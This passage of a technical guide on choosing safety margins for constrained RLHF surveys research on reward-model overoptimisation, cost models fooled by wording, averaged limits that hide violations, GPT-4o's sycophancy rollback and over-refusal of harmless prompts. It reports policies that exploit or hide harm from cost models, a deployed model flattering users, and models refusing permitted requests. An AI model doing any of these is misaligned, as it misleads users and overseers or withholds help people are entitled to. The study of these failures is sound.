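A small group of cases can have a high violation rate even when the overall rate is within its limit. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that a limit of $\alpha$ on the average violation rate guarantees only a limit of $\alpha/p$ for a group that makes up a share $p$ of cases. If 10% of prompts are about medicine, a 5% overall limit allows half of the medical answers to be harmful, provided all the others are harmless. Someone who can observe only the overall rate would have to hold it to 0.5% to guarantee at most 5% for the medical group.

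The alternative is to calibrate a threshold for each group on that group's own labelled cases. The small-sample allowance then applies to each group separately, so the rule cannot certify a limit below $1/(n+1)$ for a group with $n$ cases. A group needs 19 cases for a limit of 5% and 99 for a limit of 1%. Rahman and colleagues pool groups that are too small to calibrate alone, but the guarantee then covers only the average over the pooled groups.

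## How to tell that the margin is too small

A margin can be too small even if every calculation is correct, because the calculations rely on a cost model, a judge and test prompts that may all be misleading. The scores used in training seldom reveal the problem, since training pushes them towards acceptable values. The developer has to look at other measurements, and the right one depends on how the margin failed.

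### The score improves while quality falls

Overoptimisation occurs when training keeps raising a learned score after the responses have started to get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They treated its "gold" scores as the truth and used them to produce 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies.

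The gold score first rose and then fell. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gain in gold score followed one curve for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

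Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly gains arrive and $\beta$ how quickly overoptimisation cancels them. The gains peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, best-of-$n$ gains the most with about 150 candidates, where the KL divergence is 4. With 22,000 candidates, the divergence is 9 and a quarter of that gain is lost, even though the proxy score is higher.

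Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size barely beat chance. Policy size hardly mattered, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty worked like early stopping. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, and it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, although this may depend on the training settings.

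Random error explains part of that gap. If a score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, the share of any apparent improvement that is real equals the true value's variance divided by the total variance. Suppose training lowers the average cost score from +1 to −3, and the noise has the same variance as the true cost. The true average then falls only to −1, so an apparent margin of three points is really one point. This kind of noise shrinks a gain but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

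The same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used newer models to study how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons $M$ grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. This curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and about 95% when random noise flipped a third of the labels. (For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted about as well.)

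In their theoretical model, the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A divergence beyond $\ln(1+2pM)$ is therefore more than the data can support. With 300,000 comparisons and a $p$ of 1%, that point is 8.7, and ten times as much data would raise it by only 2.3. The figure doesn't transfer directly to reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues found to use far more divergence than best-of-$n$. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ and an idealised reweighting of sampled responses, and leave policy training for future work.

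All these curves concern rewards. The warning sign should look different under a harm limit, because the multiplier keeps the cost score near its target. The developer would see a flat cost score and a rising reward, while people find more harm in fresh responses.

Human labels are slow to collect, so an automatic alarm is useful between rounds of labelling. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes monitoring that stops training before quality collapses. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) present one such alarm in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that responses that exploit the reward model lie far from the original policy's responses in the reward model's internal representation. Their alarm tracks the share of responses that lie further out than about 99% of normal ones would. A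 share well above 1% suggests exploitation. But overcautious answers can also exploit a reward model, so a developer can't tell from the alarm alone whether the margin is too small or too large. The alarm also requires a reward model trained with their method.

### Stop each reward at its proxy point

If a learned reward tracks quality only up to some value, the developer can use that value as a constraint. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this value the proxy point. They trained GPT-2, a small and now very old model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the intent was the same. They used an average of other text metrics in place of human judgment.

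Their most successful method keeps the policy close to the original while holding both rewards at their proxy points. Its multipliers can turn negative, which pushes a reward back down when it goes too high. It scored better than ordinary training with fixed weights and was more stable when training ran three times as long.

The team then deliberately set the proxy points too high or too low. When they were 10% too high, training overoptimised the rewards, which hurt the evaluation score. When they were 10% too low, the score rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. Proxy points found by training on one reward at a time also did worse than points found for the two together, because the rewards are correlated. For a harm limit, this suggests a safe stopping point for the cost score may no longer be safe after the developer changes the reward model.

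A single search can also misplace the stopping point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method with a language model as the reward model, repeated the search several times and kept the most conservative result. This adds a margin to the stopping point, although the number of repeats only loosely determines its size. Every version needs some access to the true measure of quality, and Moskovitz and colleagues suggest occasionally pausing training to ask human evaluators.

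### Cost scores driven by alarming words

A cost model can be wrong before any optimisation begins. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts more to alarming words than to what a response means. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model scored this harmless answer +0.80, which counts as unsafe. It also gave +0.70 to a response that refused to help steal government data and contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical".

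These false alarms make a policy too cautious. The margin becomes too small when harmful content written in calm or disapproving language gets a low score. In another of the paper's examples, a policy trained with Safe RLHF called money laundering illegal and advised against it, then explained how to do it.

Training on rankings may cause part of the problem. Five responses to a prompt give a cost model ten ranked pairs but only five safe/unsafe labels. If a safe response is repeatedly ranked as more harmful than an even safer one, the rankings can outweigh its label and push its score above zero. The paper's calculation shows this happening with five responses, but it assumes that every pair raises the response's score. In real data, comparisons with unsafe responses would lower it.

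The proposed method, CS-RLHF, trains its cost model on 2,500 responses that people labelled safe or unsafe but did not rank. This cost model scored the two examples 0.05 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, where scores below 0.5 count as safe. Developers can check for the same flaw with XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmless prompts containing alarming words with truly harmful ones. A cost model whose scores depend on meaning should separate the two kinds. CS-RLHF's cost model scored 0.91 and 0.96 on two sets of responses to these prompts, while Safe RLHF's scored 0.07 and 0.32.

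### What "certifiable" covers

CS-RLHF also replaces Safe RLHF's adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty $\lambda$ and maximises

$$J_R-\lambda\max(J_C,0),$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ is the average cost score minus the limit. The penalty applies only while the average is over the limit. The paper's theorem states that the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward.

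The proof compares total scores. A policy that exceeds the limit by more than $\epsilon$ would lose more to the penalty than it could gain in reward, so a policy within the limit would score higher. With rewards up to 10 and a permitted excess of 0.05, the penalty weight $\lambda$ has to be at least 200. This assumes that the compliant policy's average reward isn't negative. If it can be, $\lambda$ has to be twice as large. The experiments used much smaller values. Even at 30, every response passed the cost model, but helpfulness fell substantially.

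The paper presents the fixed penalty as an advance because the usual guarantees for multiplier methods cover an average over training, not the final policy. That limitation isn't inherent to multipliers, since *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives a multiplier method with a guarantee for the final policy.

More importantly for the margin, the theorem doesn't cover errors in the cost model, and neither does HC-RLHF's. An appendix allows for errors, but only when the system picks among several sampled responses. Even then, it bounds the loss in a combined reward-and-penalty score, not the true cost. If the system always takes the top-scoring response, the bound gets weaker as the number of candidates grows.

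In CS-RLHF's human evaluation on 1,000 test prompts, the cost model passed 898 of the policy's responses, but people judged 56 of those (6.2%) unsafe. The prompts included deliberate attempts to get around safeguards, so ordinary traffic might well produce less harm. Still, a policy could satisfy this cost model on every response and exceed a 5% limit on unsafe responses.

CS-RLHF probably improves on Safe RLHF. In 1,172 comparisons, people found its response less harmful 677 times and more harmful 455 times, and they also slightly preferred its responses for helpfulness. On 120 jailbreak prompts, 106 of its responses counted as safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF, but safety was measured with CS-RLHF's own cost model. The experiments changed the cost model and the penalty together, so they don't show which change helped.

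### Safe responses that pay for unsafe ones

A limit on an average can hide violations even when the cost model is accurate, as proved in an earlier section. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

RePO penalises the average of $\max(C,0)$, where $C$ is a response's cost, so a safe response counts as zero and can't offset an unsafe one. For two responses that score −10 and +5, the penalty is 2.5. CS-RLHF takes the average first, gets −2.5, and applies no penalty. In each batch, RePO uses safe responses only to raise reward, and unsafe ones both to raise reward and to lower cost. The weight on cost can grow during training, up to a cap, but never falls.

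Peng and colleagues first tried an average limit on a policy that already met it, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training barely reduced the number of unsafe responses, whereas RePO did reduce it. They then compared the methods on two models:

| | Average cost score | Safe according to the training cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | +6.2 | 44% | 24% |
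| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.9 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2-3B before training | +7.5 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | −12.4 | 91% | 69% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average score from the cost model was almost seven points below the limit of zero, yet 23% of its responses were over the limit. The developer could notice this by counting the scores above zero, without a better cost model.

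RePO also earned higher rewards than Safe RLHF on both models, so the extra safety didn't reduce measured helpfulness. But the comparison may not isolate the penalty's effect, because the Alpaca version of Safe RLHF appears to be a model its developers had already released.

The last two columns come mostly from different prompts, so the gap between them doesn't measure the cost model's errors. GPT-4 still ranked RePO above Safe RLHF, which suggests that RePO's advantage isn't limited to scores from its own cost model. But GPT-4 rated more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe. RePO has no built-in margin, since a response scoring −0.1 incurs no penalty. A developer could add one by penalising $\max(C+m,0)$ instead.

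The 91% for Safe RLHF on Alpaca contrasts with the CS-RLHF tests, where Safe RLHF's cost model passed only 94 of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF policy, although people judged at least 714 of them safe. Such a large difference suggests that the prompts or the scoring set-up drastically changed the cost model's error rates, which is another reason not to use error rates from a different test.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

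OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related failure in a deployed model. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began the rollback three days later.

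The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Several changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. This fits a more general problem described in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where training that combines several rewards with fixed weights can drift towards the easier ones, even if each reward is meaningful.

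Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch because the users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

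The user trial was a weak check because its metrics included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training had rewarded. A model that had learned to please raters would do well in both training and the trial. The testers' doubts were vaguer but depended less on those ratings, and they turned out to be right.

We can learn little from the case about how large a numerical margin should be. OpenAI describes neither a limit on sycophancy nor a margin, and it published no rate of sycophantic responses. A wider margin on some other score might not have helped, because the release process didn't measure the behaviour that went wrong.

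### A short diagnostic list

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers not to rely on a high reward-model score, and to use held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks as well. For a harm limit, a developer can start with these four checks:

1. Score the same responses with a judge that played no part in training, and preferably learned from different labels. If the training cost model reports a stable harm rate while the judge reports a rising one, the policy is probably exploiting the cost model.
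2. Have people label random responses from the trained policy, including ones the cost model passed, and repeat this at several checkpoints. With 500 labels each time, a rise in true harm from 4% to 8% would show up as about 20 harmful responses becoming 40, which is unlikely to be chance. Annotators need time to check the content, because RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing, as *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) warns.
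3. Look at the 95th and 99th percentiles of the cost score as well as the average. Under a 5% limit, the 95th percentile must not be above the harm threshold. This check reveals safe responses offsetting unsafe ones, but not harm that the cost model misses.
4. Compare the average cost score on training prompts with the average on held-out prompts. If the averages are −3 and −1.5, half of a three-point margin has disappeared on new prompts. If they match, the cost model may still be wrong, because it produced both.

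## How to tell that the margin is too large

A policy with far too large a margin can pass all four of those checks, because a model that refuses nearly everything produces very little harm. To notice this mistake, the developer has to measure how much the caution reduces the model's helpfulness. This reduction is reflected in the Lagrange multiplier during training and in refusals of harmless requests afterward.

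### The price of a margin

Write $V(b)$ for the highest average reward that any policy can earn while keeping its cost at or below $b$. At the best policy, the multiplier $\lambda$ equals the slope of this curve, which is the extra reward that one more unit of permitted cost would bring. A small margin $m$ therefore costs about

$$V(b)-V(b-m)\approx\lambda m.$$

This slightly understates the lost reward. Training first removes the harm that can be avoided with the least loss of reward, so each further reduction in harm loses more reward, and the multiplier rises as the limit tightens.

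Suppose the safest policy available still has a violation rate of 1%, and the best reward at a rate of $r$ percent is $10\sqrt{r-1}$.

| Enforced limit | Best reward | Multiplier (reward per percentage point) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.0 | 2.5 |
| 3.5% | 15.8 | 3.2 |
| 2% | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.1% | 3.2 | 15.8 |
| 0.9% | No policy qualifies | Grows without bound |

Setting a margin of 1.5 percentage points under the 5% limit reduces reward by 4.2 units. This loss falls between the estimates from the multiplier at 5% (3.75 units) and the multiplier at 3.5% (4.7 units).

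The last row follows from Safe RLHF's update rule. If no policy can get under the limit, the multiplier keeps rising, and reward soon has almost no influence on training. The policy then becomes as safe as the cost model can measure, even if that makes it useless.

The enforced limit can be out of reach even though a policy can always refuse, because cost models raise false alarms about refusals too. Safe RLHF's cost model, for example, scored one refusal at +0.70. If the false-alarm rate is above the limit, training can bring the flagged rate under it only if the policy learns to avoid whatever sets off the false alarms. For a filter, the abstention floor gives a similar warning before calibration. If the multiplier keeps climbing while the cost score stays above its target, the enforced limit may be out of reach.

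### Little room inside the limit makes data expensive

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) shows that the amount of data needed to satisfy a constraint strictly depends on $\zeta$, the distance between the limit and the lowest cost that any policy can reach. In the example above, $\zeta$ is 4 points under a 5% limit and 1 point under a 2% limit.

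The room caps the multiplier. At the optimum, no policy can beat the best policy $\pi^*$ once the multiplier has priced its cost, and that includes the safest policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$. Hence

$$R(\pi_{\text{safe}})+\lambda\zeta\le R(\pi^*),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda\le\frac{R(\pi^*)-R(\pi_{\text{safe}})}{\zeta}.$$

With less room, the multiplier can be larger and each unit of margin can cost more.

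The margin $\Delta$ has to be at least as large as the error in the estimated cost. Vaswani and colleagues show that it can then cost up to $2\Delta\lambda$ in reward. The factor of two arises because the best policy may look worse than it is by $\Delta$, and it also has to meet a limit that is stricter by $\Delta$. To lose no more than $\varepsilon$ in reward, the developer needs a margin roughly proportional to $\varepsilon\zeta$. Since estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the data required grows as

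$$n\propto\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

Going from a 5% limit to a 2% limit in the example would therefore take 16 times as much data. There is also a proven matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. If the developer tolerates violations of up to $\varepsilon$, the amount of data needed no longer depends on the room, and the problem needs no more data than one without a constraint.

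The theorem assumes a finite list of states and actions, a simulator that the algorithm can query, and known costs, so it doesn't give sample sizes for a language model. But *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) finds the same $1/\zeta^2$ dependence on the room for algorithms that learn by acting instead of querying a simulator.

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

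In a language model, lost reward often takes the form of over-refusal, where the model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The standard example is a question about how to kill a Python process. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) explains that the benchmarks XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that sound risky.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tracked how over-refusal develops during training. They fine-tuned three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models ended up responding safely to more than 90% of toxic prompts, but their refusal rate on prompts that only looked toxic rose above 20%. The two rates climbed together throughout training. For part of the run, the smallest model had about a 10% probability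 of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form.

The explanation is in the gradients. When training takes a step of size $\eta$ on a harmful prompt $x$ with a refusal $y$, the log-probability of the same refusal to another prompt $x'$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x')\approx\eta\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x')\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

If the gradients for a toxic prompt and a merely toxic-looking one point in similar directions, the model learns to refuse both. Lu and colleagues measured a related similarity between the two types, using 25 prompts of each. It was high, and ordinary fine-tuning barely changed it.

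Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that training a model to refuse harmful requests also ties refusal to the harmless parts of those requests. For example, a request for a fake testimonial video contains the harmless phrases "create a video" and "can you help me". The team had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep the rest. It then rewrote the harmless versions in three stages, each less like the original. After training with a 20% weight on refusal examples, a Llama 3 model refused 71% of the closest versions and 45% of the most distant ones, up from 4% and 2% before training.

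The usual remedy is to add ordinary, harmless examples to the training data, but these may be too unlike the harmful prompts to help. With about 22,000 general instructions added, the same model refused 95.75% of grade-school mathematics problems. When Xue and colleagues instead used 248 harmless examples built from the harmful prompts, it refused 0.99%. The model then complied with slightly more harmful requests, between 2% and 8% on three benchmarks, up from at most 1.4%. The 95.75% refusal rate is extreme and presumably depends on the training settings, since Lu and colleagues added the same kind of general data and reported nothing like it. Even with the 248 examples, the model refused 59% of the prompts in a hard version of OR-Bench.

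Studies have reached different but compatible findings about whether models' internal representations distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of three models. The classifiers separated malicious prompts from plainly benign ones, but put prompts from OR-Bench on the malicious side. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found that the two kinds were visibly distinct in a middle layer of Llama 2 and increasingly overlapped in later ones. A classifier trained only on easy cases may rely on risky wording, even if the hidden states contain enough information to do better.

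Chen and colleagues also explain why correct labels may not be enough. The gradients from harmful prompts resemble one another, so they add up to a strong push in a few directions. For a harmless prompt that looks risky, this push is more closely aligned with the gradient for refusing than with the gradient for helping. Their method removes those directions from the gradients of the risky-looking prompts and leaves the harmful prompts' gradients unchanged. It reduced over-refusal by up to 14% relative to the next-best method, with safety about the same or slightly better.

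### A strict threshold or a bad ranking

Many needless refusals can be a sign that the margin is too large, but they can also occur because the cost model ranks many harmless responses above harmful ones. Shrinking the margin works only if the model ranks harmful responses above harmless ones and the threshold is too low.

Suppose a policy writes 80 harmful and 920 harmless responses. Two filters, each with its own cost model, at first give the same results. The developer then loosens both filters.

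| | Harmful responses let through | Harmless responses blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either filter, strict threshold | 10 | 184 (20%) |
| Good ranking, looser threshold | 14 | 28 (3%) |
| Bad ranking, looser threshold | 38 | 138 (15%) |

With the good ranking, the developer gets rid of most needless refusals by letting through four more harmful responses. With the bad ranking, the filter still blocks 15% of harmless responses even after it lets through all 38 harmful ones that the exact binomial test allows. The developer can't tell which case applies from the strict setting alone, and has to move the threshold and count both kinds of error.

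Youden's J summarizes ranking quality at a given threshold in a single number, the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. It equals $Se+Sp-1$, the denominator in the judge correction. *RefusalBench* (2026) used it to compare frontier models on biological research prompts. The model that best separated the risk levels ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Among three releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, the one that refused most had the lowest J, so its extra refusals fell too often on harmless prompts.

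The same distinction applies to a policy's own refusals, and Lu and colleagues showed that ranking can improve separately. Before the usual safety training, they added a stage that pushes apart the model's internal representations of toxic prompts and prompts that only look toxic. The table shows refusal results on OR-Bench and safety results on five harmfulness benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
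|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused, standard training | 28% | 66% | 41% |
| Harmless prompts refused, with extra stage | 17% | 29% | 15% |
| Safe responses to toxic prompts, standard training | 72% | 95% | 93% |
| Safe responses to toxic prompts, with extra stage | 81% | 94% | 91% |

For the smallest model, both kinds of error fell at once, which moving a threshold can't achieve. For the two larger models, needless refusals fell by more than half, while safety dropped by one or two points. However, a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred their answers after the extra stage to those from standard training only 46% of the time.

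### A second constraint on refusing safe prompts

The developer can also limit needless refusals directly. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) train a model to stay close to a helpful reference policy while constraining the probability of a standard refusal to be high on every unsafe prompt and low on every safe one. These constraints are pointwise, meaning that they apply to each prompt and not to the average, so easy prompts can't compensate for hard ones. Each training example therefore gets its own multiplier.

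Pointwise constraints easily become impossible to satisfy, since a single mislabelled prompt is enough. Hounie and colleagues therefore allow each prompt to exceed its limit by an amount $u$, at a price of $\beta u^2$. The best $u$ is where the marginal price, $2\beta u$, equals the marginal gain in the objective, $\lambda$. So

$$u=\frac{\lambda}{2\beta},$$

and the prompts whose constraints cost most to enforce get the most leeway. This also stops the multipliers of impossible prompts from growing forever.

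The experiments tested the method on Llama-7B, a small, old model, using unsafe prompts from BeaverTails. For comparison, they also included training with limits on the average. The three such limits below required each token of the refusal to have a typical probability of about 73%, 76% and 79%. Helpfulness is the win rate against the starting model on ordinary instructions.

| | Helpfulness | Unsafe prompts refused | Responses judged harmless |
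|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 0% | 30% |
| Average limit, loose | 49.6% | 40% | 57% |
| Average limit, medium | 44.2% | 70% | 88% |
| Average limit, strict | 41.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Pointwise | 45.0% | 99.8% | 97% |
| Pointwise with leeway ($\beta=20$) | 46.8% | 73% | 77% |

In a real model, helpfulness fell by about eight points across the three average limits as the margin increased. Pointwise constraints achieved nearly the same refusal rate with a five-point drop. They also reduced the average violation on the worst 5% of test prompts to 0.09, compared with 0.31 under an average limit. In a separate task, ranking search results, tightening the average limit left the large violations in place, so a bigger margin on an average can reduce usefulness without fixing the cases that matter most. The results for average limits are noisy, though. Across repeated runs of the strict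 average limit, the share of harmless responses averaged 78%, with a standard deviation of 30 points.

The experiments provide little evidence about over-refusal, because the safe prompts in the second constraint and the prompts in the helpfulness test were all ordinary instructions. Xue and colleagues' results suggest that such prompts are too unlike harmful ones to keep a model from refusing borderline harmless prompts. A developer who adopts this method should include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in both the constraint and the test.

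The method also didn't always generalise. When Hounie and colleagues trained on an earlier safety dataset, the constraints changed the likelihood of unsafe responses in the training data but left it almost the same in the test data. They switched to a larger dataset and kept only examples on which all annotators agreed. In another experiment, on preference data, the method ranked 5% more training pairs correctly than a rival method, but the same number of test pairs. Each multiplier can enforce a constraint only on its own training prompt, and prompts the model has never seen have no multiplier.

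### Refusal rates of deployed models

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as the controllers of a robot that assists patients. On average, the models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, and 44 of them refused fewer than 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from the newest Claude generation at the time, refused 33.5% and 25.9%.

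Across the 72 models, the rate of needless refusals had no significant correlation with the rate of safety violations. In the training experiments, safety and over-refusal rose together as one model's training became stricter. The 72 models also differ in how well they distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones, so a developer with a fixed model still faces a trade-off that doesn't appear in the comparison across models.

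Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen conversations for a few severe kinds of harm. Lowering their blocking threshold stops more harmful exchanges but also more harmless ones. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and in early 2026 that a redesigned version refused about 0.05% of traffic. The classifiers themselves changed, so the drop can't be attributed to a looser threshold alone.

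Such figures look tiny partly because most traffic is unrelated to the filtered subjects. If 1% of conversations concerned biology and chemistry, and all the extra refusals were in those conversations, an overall increase of 0.38 percentage points would mean refusing an additional 38% of them. The developer should therefore measure needless refusals separately for the subjects a filter covers.

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a training approach based on the safety of the answer rather than the apparent intent of the request. The model is trained to be as helpful as the safety policy allows, for instance by explaining a dual-use topic in general terms and leaving out details that would enable harm. A strict limit can therefore remove some detail from the answer to a doubtful request without leading to a full refusal.

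Partial answers make refusal rates harder to interpret. *RefusalBench* found that nine of 18 frontier models gave partial answers to dual-use prompts, which a yes-or-no count of refusals misses. Finding out whether those answers would meaningfully help someone with bad intentions requires evaluating their content separately.

### When caution causes harm

In constrained training, a refusal counts as lost reward, but it can also cause harm. A patient may need help that a robot refuses to give, and an engineer may need an answer to fix a security hole.

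A developer can compare the harm a filter prevents with the harm it does by blocking legitimate answers. Suppose a harmful answer does 20 times as much damage as leaving a legitimate question unanswered. Blocking a response that has probability $p$ of being harmful is then worthwhile only when $20p>1-p$, or when $p$ is above about 4.8%. A filter that blocks 1,000 responses, each with a 2% chance of harm, prevents about 20 harmful answers and leaves about 980 legitimate questions unanswered, so it does more than twice as much damage as it prevents. If a harmful answer were 1,000 times as bad, blocking would be right at any probability above about 0.1%. A margin that is too large for one subject can therefore be too small for a more dangerous one.

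There is little evidence on how much harm refusals cause. The health-attendant test shows that models decline harmless instructions in a medical setting, and *RefusalBench* shows that they decline harmless research questions, but neither measures the consequences. Zhang and colleagues argue that frustrated users may turn against the values the refusals are meant to protect, but they don't measure whether this happens. For now, the factor of 20 in such a calculation has to come from expert judgment.

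## Choose the number and revise it

The methods so far have to produce one number, the violation rate that training should aim for. The main difficulty is allowing for each error exactly once. In the running example, where the limit is 5%, the target is 2.3%, or 3.1% if the developer can pay for four times as many labels.

### The procedure in order

1. State the limit as a rate of true harm in use. Settle the definition of harm in writing.
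2. Check that some available policy can meet the limit without refusing too much. Kotte also puts this check first. If no policy can, a better model may help: in Kotte's tests, the average error fell from 49% to 36% as one family of models grew from 3 to 14 billion parameters.
3. List the errors and estimate the size of each in percentage points.
4. Choose a method for each error. Some errors need a margin, and others disappear if the developer collects the right data.
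5. Train to the tightened limit, converted to the scale of the judge that counts harm during training.
6. Test the finished policy once, on fresh responses that people have labelled.
7. If it passes, release it and monitor a random sample of real conversations.
8. Revise the target as evidence comes in, but leave the stated limit alone unless the people who set it decide to change it.

### From a 5% limit to a 2.3% target

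Suppose the developer can afford 1,000 human labels for the final test and accepts a 5% chance of approving a policy that is over the limit.

The first deduction is for changed prompts. In the error budget's example, risky prompts had a violation rate 25 points higher than ordinary ones. If their share of traffic grew from 10% to 14%, the overall rate could rise by one point. A developer who wants to allow for that growth needs a true rate of at most 4.0% on release day.

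The second margin is for sampling noise. Under the exact binomial bound, 29 harmful responses in 1,000 give an upper limit of 3.9% on the true rate, and 30 give slightly more than 4.0%, so the pass mark is 29.

A policy with a true rate of 2.9% would still fail this test almost half the time. A policy needs a true rate of 2.3% to pass about nine times in ten. This last deduction makes a failed test less likely but doesn't make a policy that passes any safer.

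| | Points deducted | Rate left |
|---|---|---|
| Stated limit | | 5.0% |
| Changed prompts | 1.0 | 4.0% |
| Sampling noise in 1,000 labels | 1.1 | 2.9% |
| Room to pass nine times in ten | 0.6 | 2.3% |

A policy with 35 harmful responses in 1,000 passed the plain 5% test earlier, with a ceiling of 4.6%. It fails here because the extra percentage point for changed prompts raises the ceiling to 5.6%.

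During training, the developer sees only the judge's flagged rate. The first judge in the error budget catches 85% of harmful responses and passes 98.5% of harmless ones, so a true harmful rate of 2.3% corresponds to a flagged rate of 3.4%. The second catches 60% and passes 99.5%, so the same true rate corresponds to a flagged rate of 1.9%. If the 35 flags came from the first judge, the policy is already close to its target, but if they came from the second, its true rate is about 5%, more than twice the target.

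Double counting usually starts when someone adds up every margin in the error budget. The margins are 1.1 points for sampling noise, 1.1 for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, 1.0 for luck in choosing among ten checkpoints, and 1.0 for changed prompts. Adding a guess of 1.0 for training towards the cost model's mistakes brings the total to 5.2 points, which is more than the limit.

Three of those items don't belong in the release decision. People label the finished policy's responses, so the test counts harm that the judge missed, including harm that the policy learned to hide from the cost model during training. The developer also chooses the checkpoint before drawing the test sample, so a checkpoint that looked good by luck has no advantage in the test. These errors still affect how likely the policy is to pass, so training is the place to deal with them. If a judge has to label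 the final test, the release margin has to cover the judge's errors too.

Using a pessimistic cost model can also count the safety margin twice, in a less obvious way. The model already keeps the true rate below the enforced limit, so combining it with a 2.3% limit may produce a policy with a true rate of 1.5% that refuses far too much. Human labels on a separate development set will reveal this, and the developer can then loosen the limit.

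### When the two mistakes have different costs

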